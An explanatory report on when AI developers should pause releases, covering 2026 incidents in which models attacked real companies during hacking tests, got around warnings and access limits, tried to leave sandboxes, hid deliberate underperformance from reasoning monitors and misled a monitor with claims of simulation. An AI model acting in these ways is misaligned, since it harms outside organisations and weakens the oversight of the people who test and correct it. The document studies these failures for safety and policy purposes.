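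OpenAI's main evidence on the risk of Astra acting on its own was that Astra behaved better than Sol. In one test, the models encountered a warning or an access restriction while doing office work. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

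Astra behaved better than Sol, which is good evidence of improvement but weaker evidence that Astra was safe enough. Sol had just taken part in a serious break-in, so behaving better than Sol is a low standard. Astra was also far better at hacking, so one lapse could do more damage. For example, using invented figures, if Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol but each lapse did three times the harm, the expected harm would rise by half. OpenAI therefore still needed the extra monitoring after the model's behaviour had improved.

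The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated hacking test where the internet seemed to have been switched on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, but a company cannot foresee every instruction it will need. Astra may have attacked in some runs because it recognised that the targets were simulated, and the institute did not know how often this happened.

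In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring also had a weakness. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to reveal misbehaviour there. When told to do badly on a test without getting caught, it could usually hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions were much better at catching obvious attacks, and caught every attack on the planted targets in OpenAI's hacking test. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that good behaviour was the main protection and monitoring a second layer.

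That argument is reasonable for the danger that had worried OpenAI most, since a cyberattack usually involves visible actions that a monitor can catch. It is less convincing for less visible misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, where the model's reasoning may be the only clue. Astra's release therefore depended on both test scores and a judgement about which kinds of harm were likely.

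OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme on 3 September and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with the restricted release of Mythos. The two releases were only partly similar, because Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, while OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely almost at once and restrict only some of its abilities.

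### Written rules and the value of the time

Even in Astra's case, the written rule explains only part of what OpenAI did. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in response to the breach and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a danger that its policy did not make a condition of release. A company that followed only its written rules would have missed that danger, so improvised decisions can be good ones. But a company can drop an improvised restriction as freely as it imposed it. Anthropic had set no condition for ending its restriction, so customers and competitors could not tell how much progress would be enough. The government's request to OpenAI had a similar problem, since the preview ended on a date and the public had no test for judging whether that was the right time.

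The evidence that delaying release improved safety is strongest for Astra. OpenAI extended its monitoring to work it had previously left unmonitored, which outsiders could in principle check. Astra's better jailbreak scores are harder to attribute to the delay, because OpenAI compared it with an older model, Sol, and much of the improvement came from training methods that OpenAI might have used anyway. For Mythos, the gain was a public model with working restrictions on hacking, plus an unknown number of repaired flaws. There is no public evidence of a gain for GPT-5.6.

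A developer could make the next delay easier to judge by running the same safeguard tests at the start and end and publishing both results. If the safeguards stopped 80% of attacks at the start and 98% at the end, outsiders would have a reasonable idea of what the delay had achieved. If the figure barely changed, they could ask why the developer considered the model ready.

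## How far test results can support a decision to pause

A developer can only pause for a danger it knows about. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5's behaviour before releasing it in June 2026, but the audit did not reveal that the model might attack real organisations. The model did break into one during an Anthropic hacking test, and the company found out only in July, when it searched its old records. Tests can also wrongly flag a safe model, which would delay its release needlessly.

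### Why a test can miss a danger

The simplest reason a test can miss an ability is weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it tools, room to reason and several attempts. If a model can carry out an attack on 5% of tries, a tester who makes ten tries has a 60% chance of seeing no success. With 50 tries, the chance falls to about 8%. The format of the test matters too. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier tests treated models like chatbots and questioned them as a user would. A model that describes an attack badly in one reply may still carry it out when given a computer and a day to work.

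Testers may also stop too early. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 first came across the outside company's system at its 1,816th action. If the testers had ended that run after 1,000 actions, they would have recorded no break-in.

Testers may also never think of the situation in which a model would misbehave. Before the incidents, Anthropic had not tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. Afterward, it built three simulated tests: an exercise of this kind, a set of coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing or leaving its sandbox, and a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the share of runs in which each of four models misbehaved.

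| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A developer that ran only the third test would have cleared all four models. The test can detect bad behavior, since a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs. A developer that ran only the sandbox test would have thought Mythos 5.1 very well behaved.

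Models may also behave better in a test because they recognise it as one. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that models can often recognise a test, but not that they behave differently when they do. Anthropic found some evidence of such a difference when it questioned Mythos 5 about its break-in. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

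The software that checks a model's work also has weaknesses. Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to flag fewer actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

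### Why a test can raise a false alarm

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In every run of the new hacking exercise where a model did severe harm, it had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. A model that attacks a fake company might not attack a real one. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tries to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often ordinary users would create similar conditions, so the 82% is not a forecast.

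Dismissing the result would be too generous, though, because Mythos 5 also wrote, wrongly, that it was in a simulation during the real break-in. Anthropic later reran parts of that incident with edits that made it clearer the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in 33% of runs, and Anthropic can't yet say how much of that figure is a false alarm.

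Grading errors can cause false alarms, as they did in 2025 when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Having people read the flagged answers helps, but a developer may not have time for that in the last week before a launch.

Testers can usually catch more dangers by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters flagged over 40% of the turns in each of its three main incidents, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But Anthropic does not use those filters in hacking tests, because they flag so much legitimate work that it could not run the tests.

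A real warning in test results can be hard to tell from noise. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some exercises that taught the model to accept failure when something legitimately blocked a task. It trained another without them, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation between earlier runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. No plausible pause rule would have stopped the release over a difference that small.

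### What error rates mean for a pause

Suppose 1,000 new models come up for release and 10% of them have a dangerous ability. A test catches 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It therefore flags 70 of the 100 dangerous models and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 160 flagged models, 70 (about 44%) are dangerous. The test clears the other 840 models, 30 of which (about 3.6%) are dangerous.

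The test in this example is a useful one. Before it, any model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a positive result more than quadruples that. But most flagged models are still safe, simply because safe models are so much more common. The results change a great deal with the share of models that are dangerous to begin with:

| Dangerous models among all those tested | Dangerous models among those flagged | Dangerous models among those cleared |
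|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 44% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 88% | 25% |

A clean result is therefore less reassuring for a model that people already had good reason to fear, such as one much more capable than any earlier model. If such a model had a 50% chance of being dangerous before the test, it would still have a 25% chance after passing.

In the main example, a rule that pauses a release whenever the test is positive causes 160 pauses, 90 of them unnecessary, and lets 30 dangerous models through. To reduce the unnecessary pauses, a developer might run a second test on the flagged models and release any that pass. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it flags 49 of the 70 dangerous models and nine of the 90 safe ones. Unnecessary pauses drop from 90 to nine, but 21 more dangerous models are released, for a total of 51. A developer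 can do this without meaning any harm, by checking positive results more closely than negative ones.

The other rule pauses every release until the developer has ruled out the danger. No test can bring the risk to zero, so the rule needs a threshold. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous must be below 1%. That chance is 3.6% after one clean result, about 1.2% after two and about 0.4% after three, so the developer needs three clean results. Only about three dangerous models would pass all three tests, but about 244 of the 900 safe models, more than a quarter, would fail at least one and be held up until someone could explain the failures.

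Those figures again assume that the tests' errors are independent. If a model passes the first test because it recognises tests, it will probably pass the second and third for the same reason. In the worst case, the chance stays at 3.6% however many times the developer repeats the test. As when developers share findings, a different method would add more evidence than another run of the same test.

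Rare behaviour is harder still to rule out. In its first search, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs where a model might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 of those runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including a break-in. The figure is rough, since four of the six runs came from the same exercise, but it shows why a few hundred clean runs are weak evidence of how a model will behave over millions of tasks.

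Which rule is better depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a pause would fully prevent the harm, it is justified when the chance of danger times the size of the harm exceeds the loss from waiting. The harm must be more than about 2.3 times as large as that loss if the chance of danger is 44%, and about 28 times as large if it is 3.6%. A few weeks' delay easily meets both conditions for a model that might help kill thousands of people, so the stricter rule makes sense in that case. If a model might write spam, a company could reasonably wait for a positive result before pausing.

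Developers don't know the true error rates of their tests, so they can't simply do this calculation. To measure how often a test misses a danger, they need models they already know are dangerous. The model Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat is one example, and developers could build more. A pause rule would be easier to trust if the developer said how many such models its tests had caught.

### How companies respond to outside findings

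Even a correct finding has no effect unless the developer acts on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, four researchers looked for public evidence that developers had done so. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

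The researchers classified a minority of the findings, 211, as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no such response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

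The requirement for credit makes the 86% hard to interpret. A company counts as not having responded if it read a report and fixed the flaw without mentioning the report, or if it had already found the flaw itself. Companies often have reasons to keep quiet about a fix, including the risk of pointing attackers to customers who still use the old version. The researchers also had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate, and others might have judged differently. The study is good evidence that the public usually can't tell whether a company acted on a warning, but much weaker evidence that companies ignored 86% of warnings.

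A company could settle the question with little effort by replying publicly to each serious finding, even if only to disagree. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. The most useful of these for a pause rule would be requiring the company to reply before launch.

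### Who the evaluators depend on

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them, and found that developers ran 68% themselves. The same few outside evaluators worked with several developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Most of the other funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The survey was limited to what evaluators and funders disclose.

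An evaluator paid by a developer has an obvious reason to judge it leniently. Dependence on access creates a similar pressure even without payment, since a developer can decline to invite a harsh critic back. METR, which lists its model tests alongside its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in partnership with those developers. In 2025 it tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company's involvement. Their developers release open-weight models, which an evaluator can download without asking.

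The terms of access also determine what the public learns. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with its confidential material. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns about exit clauses, which let a developer withhold adverse findings so that the public learns only that a review took place. Disputes over what to include in the published summary may also delay it until it is too late to affect a release. Developers can give up this control, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when they supplied non-public information for METR's Frontier Risk Report without requiring METR to get their approval before publishing.

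*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's expanded work would produce meaningful oversight. One early result is encouraging. In August, Anthropic came across records of its fourth break-in while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate the first three. The initial agreement gave METR eight weeks and allowed Anthropic's staff to discuss confidential information with it.

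### Break-ins during tests

Withholding a release keeps a model from customers, but the developer still has to run the model to test it. In 2026, models from several developers attacked real companies during testing.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic began two days after the announcement and had identified three incidents by the following day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. This is probably the clearest example from 2026 of one developer's disclosure helping another find a problem, and the disclosure did not require a confidential channel.

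In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and used what it obtained from one of them to access a security company's data. An internal research model broke into a third company, then stopped when it identified the target as real. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried several times to abandon its task but still broke into outside systems.

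Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that view in September and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

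Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Meta disclosed a similar break-in in August. It was investigating how one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

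When a model stops, that is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems. Anthropic's research model also stopped, and in July the company took this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. Anthropic later reran the model from the same point in the record, and it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns.

Irregular, which also tested Astra, ran the tests in which the Anthropic, Google and Meta models got out, and the same fault in its test environment affected all three developers. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant developers in late July and had since fixed the known problems. A few firms do much of this testing, and an evaluator that works for several companies can spread mistakes as well as useful lessons among them.

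As with the Hugging Face breach, a pause on releases would not have prevented these incidents. For the tests, Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that its public products have, and it calculated that its current filters would have blocked all three main incidents. Customers would therefore have had a safer version than the testers did. A strict pause rule could increase the risk, because a developer that must rule out a danger will run the unprotected version more often and for longer.

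Developers should treat safety tests themselves as dangerous. Anthropic now uses live monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it sets requirements for partners who test unreleased models without safeguards. A developer can also stop testing, as Anthropic did with all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of internet access. That can only be a short-term measure, because the developer also stops learning what its models can do.

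Tests without internet access are less realistic. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed access in its tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent invented online identities to put pressure on someone, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. An evaluator that allows internet access therefore needs someone to monitor the entire test.

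### The dispute over internal use

Developers also use unreleased models for their own work. Mills reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and keep them for internal use. Companies could then sell access to products in science, mathematics and business without releasing the models themselves. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

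Keeping a model internal has advantages. Criminals can't sign up for it, competitors can't copy its outputs, and the developer can watch a few thousand users more closely than many millions. But those users work near the company's most valuable systems, including the code and data it uses to build the next model. Outsiders also have much less chance to find flaws, and the public might not know the model exists.

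An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. Mills had enough sources to establish that the debate exists, but not to determine how many employees take each side.

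*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment in late September 2026 and paused training for the second time in three months. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies often have not gone through much safety testing, and that some internal safeguards are not in place. He also suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release do not reflect how they have actually used the model.

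If Chan is right, a model could pass every release test and its developer could still know little about the risk from internal use. The developer would need to test the model before staff start using it, with the same tools, permissions and monitoring that will be in place when they do. A bad result would call for restricting staff access, whatever the developer had decided about customer access.

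## Pausing alone and pausing together

If one developer holds a model back while competitors release similar ones, it loses customers and the public faces much the same danger. A delay does more good when every developer waits, and each is likely to lose fewer customers. In 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for developers to slow down together, though their proposals mostly concern training rather than release.

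### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a model that needs several more months of safety work. Each can wait or release now. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B. The values are invented and combine revenue, reputation and the company's own share of the harm from any disaster.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
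| A releases | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by waiting and 11 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing. Releasing is one unit better either way, so A releases, and B does the same for the same reason. Both get 4, though they would each have gotten 10 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. Promising to wait doesn't change either company's choice, because neither is penalized for breaking the promise.

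Now suppose an outside body can verify who has released, and fines a developer 2 units for releasing while the other waits. Releasing alone is then worth 9, so neither developer gains by breaking a joint wait. But if B releases anyway, A still gets 4 by releasing and only 3 by waiting. The bad outcome is therefore stable too, and A's choice depends on how far it trusts B. If p is the chance that B waits:

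value of waiting = 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p

value of releasing = 9p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 5p

Waiting is better for A only if p is above one half. If the outside body catches only 80% of lone releases, p has to be above 0.625, and if it catches fewer than half, waiting is worse however much A trusts B to wait. The fine would remove the bad outcome only if it also applied when both developers release. A would then get 2 by joining B's release and 3 by waiting. Developers that have all broken an agreement are unlikely to fine each other, so this fine would probably need to be backed by law.

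Among other things, the model leaves out that developers face this choice with every new AI system, which makes waiting easier to sustain. If one early release leads both developers to release early from then on, the developer that broke the agreement gains one unit now and loses six in every later round. Waiting is then stable, even without a fine, as long as each round has at least a one-in-seven chance of being followed by another. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a developer that expects its next system to give it a permanent lead, perhaps by speeding up its own research, because it doesn't expect later rounds to matter.

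A third developer outside the agreement makes waiting harder. Suppose C releases regardless of what A and B do, and this takes 4 units from a developer that is waiting and 1 from a developer that has released. A and B now get 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both release, so they would still rather wait together. But a developer that releases alone gets 10, or 8 after the fine, so the fine would have to exceed 4 to keep both waiting.

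The model also assumes that A and B agree about the danger. Felstead points out that each company may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should be the one to keep going. The table also leaves out the public. Two developers might both prefer to release an AI model that the people it endangers would want held back.

The game predicts that nobody will wait alone, yet OpenAI delayed Astra while its competitors carried on. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Short delays probably have different payoffs, since a developer would lose few customers in a few weeks but could lose many after another public break-in. Long delays fit the game better. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit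 concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but as Felstead notes, no company paused.

### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

Felstead considers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) the most developed proposal for a coordinated pause. It has five steps:

1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.
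2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once it meets defined safety thresholds.

This scheme stops development as well as release. It also links sharing findings to pausing, because companies must act on each other's test results. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer comply.

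| Version | Why a developer would pause | Effect in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Makes releasing alone less attractive, by an unknown amount |
| Formal agreement | A commitment to the other developers | Works if they can detect and punish a breach |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests every member's models | Improves detection, but still needs a penalty |
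| Legal duty | A law that requires tests and pauses | Can penalise a release even when everyone releases |

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was a fair test of the voluntary version of the scheme. OpenAI paused some of its training, and its public disclosure served as a warning to Anthropic, so most of the scheme happened without any agreement. Other developers did not pause, and that is the step that needs coordination. OpenAI also set its own conditions for resuming, whereas the scheme would have used thresholds defined in advance.

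The breach also would not have fitted the scheme's trigger well, because a test of dangerous abilities would only have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol was good at hacking, which OpenAI already knew. An agreement written today would need both serious incidents and test scores as triggers.

Claude Mythos Preview fits the trigger better. Under the scheme, OpenAI would have had to pause work on similar models once Anthropic had found how well Mythos Preview could hack. In fact, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security teams a month later. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI restricted its model too, but the scheme depends heavily on what counts as "similar". Someone would have to decide whether a competitor's model is close enough to the one that failed, probably before anyone has tested the competitor's model for the same ability.

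A shared trigger also makes both correct warnings and false alarms more likely. Suppose five developers have similar models, and each runs a test that catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If all five models are dangerous, the chance that at least one test catches the danger is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. If all five are safe, the chance of at least one false alarm, which would make all five companies pause unnecessarily, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Both figures assume that the tests make independent mistakes. A quick second check before the others have to stop would avoid many of these false alarms but would miss some real dangers.

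The scheme does give developers less reason to avoid looking for problems in their own models. A developer that finds a problem loses less ground if its competitors have to stop too than if it stops alone. But a company that is well behind might welcome a failed test, because the leader would also have to stop. This is a reason to have an independent auditor run the tests.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

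A pause on release is the easier kind to verify, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. But a developer could sell the model quietly to a few large customers, or add its new abilities to an older product and call that an update. An agreement would have to specify which of these count as a release, and inspectors would need to see customer lists and records of model versions.

A pause in training is much harder to verify. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) compares it with nuclear arms control, where inspectors can look for missile silos. A company can train a model inside a private data centre, and a better algorithm leaves no physical evidence. Some work is also moving onto classified military networks, where eight technology firms, including OpenAI and Google, agreed in May 2026 to deploy AI for the US Defense Department.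 Anthropic itself has acknowledged that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. Inspectors need to know what chips are running as well as how many there are, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

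Embedded evaluators face the same redaction and access problems as other outside reviewers, but these problems should matter less when checking a pause. Competitors only need to know whether Anthropic has stopped training, and an evaluator they trust can tell them that without revealing how the company trains its models.

Evaluators can report a breach but can't punish it. The closest thing to a common rule so far is an accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Better audits would help detect breaches, but without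 a penalty, a developer in the game still gains by releasing alone.

### How a pause ends

A pause with a fixed end date, like the six-month pause proposed in 2023, is easy to check, but it can end with the danger unchanged. A pause that ends when models pass a safety test is tied to the danger, but it could last indefinitely if the test is too strict, and developers will argue for an easier test as their losses grow. An agreement could combine the two by setting a test and a review after, say, 60 days, when a neutral body would have to give reasons for any extension.

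The members also have to decide whether to resume together. If each can resume as soon as its own model passes, a careful company doesn't have to wait for a slow one, but the companies are again racing each other, now to finish their safety work. If everyone has to wait for the last company, a company that is behind has a strong incentive to take its time.

If the pause ends as soon as any non-member releases a comparable model, the least careful developer in the world decides how long it lasts. If the pause continues, members keep delaying their own releases for a benefit that may have largely disappeared. A sensible compromise might be to let members release their models but keep the safeguards in place, since the outsider's model does not make theirs any safer.

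### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic started the year's debate on 4 June with an essay on AI that builds its own successors. It wanted the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same terms and could verify it. Two days earlier, OpenAI had argued that elected governments, not companies, should set the pace. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Fudan University treats as inconsistent with Anthropic's appeal. That criticism is a little unfair, because Anthropic had only offered to stop if others did, but the releases do show that a conditional offer changes little until someone accepts it.

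Amodei next proposed that the government require tests of finished models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and have the power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

On 28 July employees of several frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). That is a much smaller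 request than a pause, which probably helps explain why so many people could sign it. OpenAI endorsed the aim, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

By September the requests had become more urgent. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. Amodei's essay followed about a week later. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically and because the agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

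Amodei's plan has three steps, which he thinks need not happen strictly in order. The first is embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November he turned the plan into five principles for legislation, including risk assessments for commercial models and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

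In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. This is a good reason for someone else to decide when a pause begins and ends, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing a limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

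| Proposal | What it would slow | Main thing it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's essay, June | Training and other development | The option of a verified pause in several countries |
| Amodei's proposal, June | Release | Compulsory tests and government power to block a model |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Training and other development | Tools for slowing down, in case they become necessary |
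| State lawmakers, September | Training and other development | An immediate agreement between developers |
| Amodei's essay, September | Mainly training, though safety work could also delay releases | Embedded evaluators, then agreed limits |
| OpenAI's proposal, November | Mainly training | Limits on ability that loosen as safeguards improve |

A company could follow most of these proposals to the letter and still release a finished model with weak safeguards.

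### Measuring a limit

A shared limit needs a shared measure. Pachocki proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. At each point in a test passage, the model gives a probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

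loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the right continuation a probability of 1/4 every time, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. A better model that gives it 1/3 every time has a perplexity of 3. A limit on perplexity would therefore be a minimum that developers agree not to go below until they can show, for example, that they can still monitor their models. Developers would have to use the same test passages and adjust for different models dividing text into pieces of different sizes.

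Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they showed competitors where the company stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this and quoted a METR employee who thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a limit on computing power alone would allow increasingly capable models.

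In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company, published its figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that loss doesn't measure.

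This last drawback is a serious safety problem. After the Hugging Face breach, the training OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would not have covered it, and might have led OpenAI to do more of it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. It compares open-weight models released at different times but with the same perplexity. Their scores on an index of general ability rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same ratio holds for closed models, a year under the limit would bring roughly as much progress as six ordinary months. It may well not hold, as Ivanov says. Developers that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the slowdown could be smaller.

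A combined limit would be harder to get around. It might use perplexity and tests of finished models, including tests for the dangerous abilities that safety frameworks already cover. Pachocki mentions other measurements alongside loss, so the proposal would allow this.

### The case against delay

People who want to slow AI down often believe in its benefits too. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists new businesses, scientific discoveries and better defence against cyberattacks as other benefits. If AI leads to a treatment that saves 100,000 people a year, delaying it by three months would lead to 25,000 more deaths. These deaths are easy to ignore because nobody can identify the people who would have lived.

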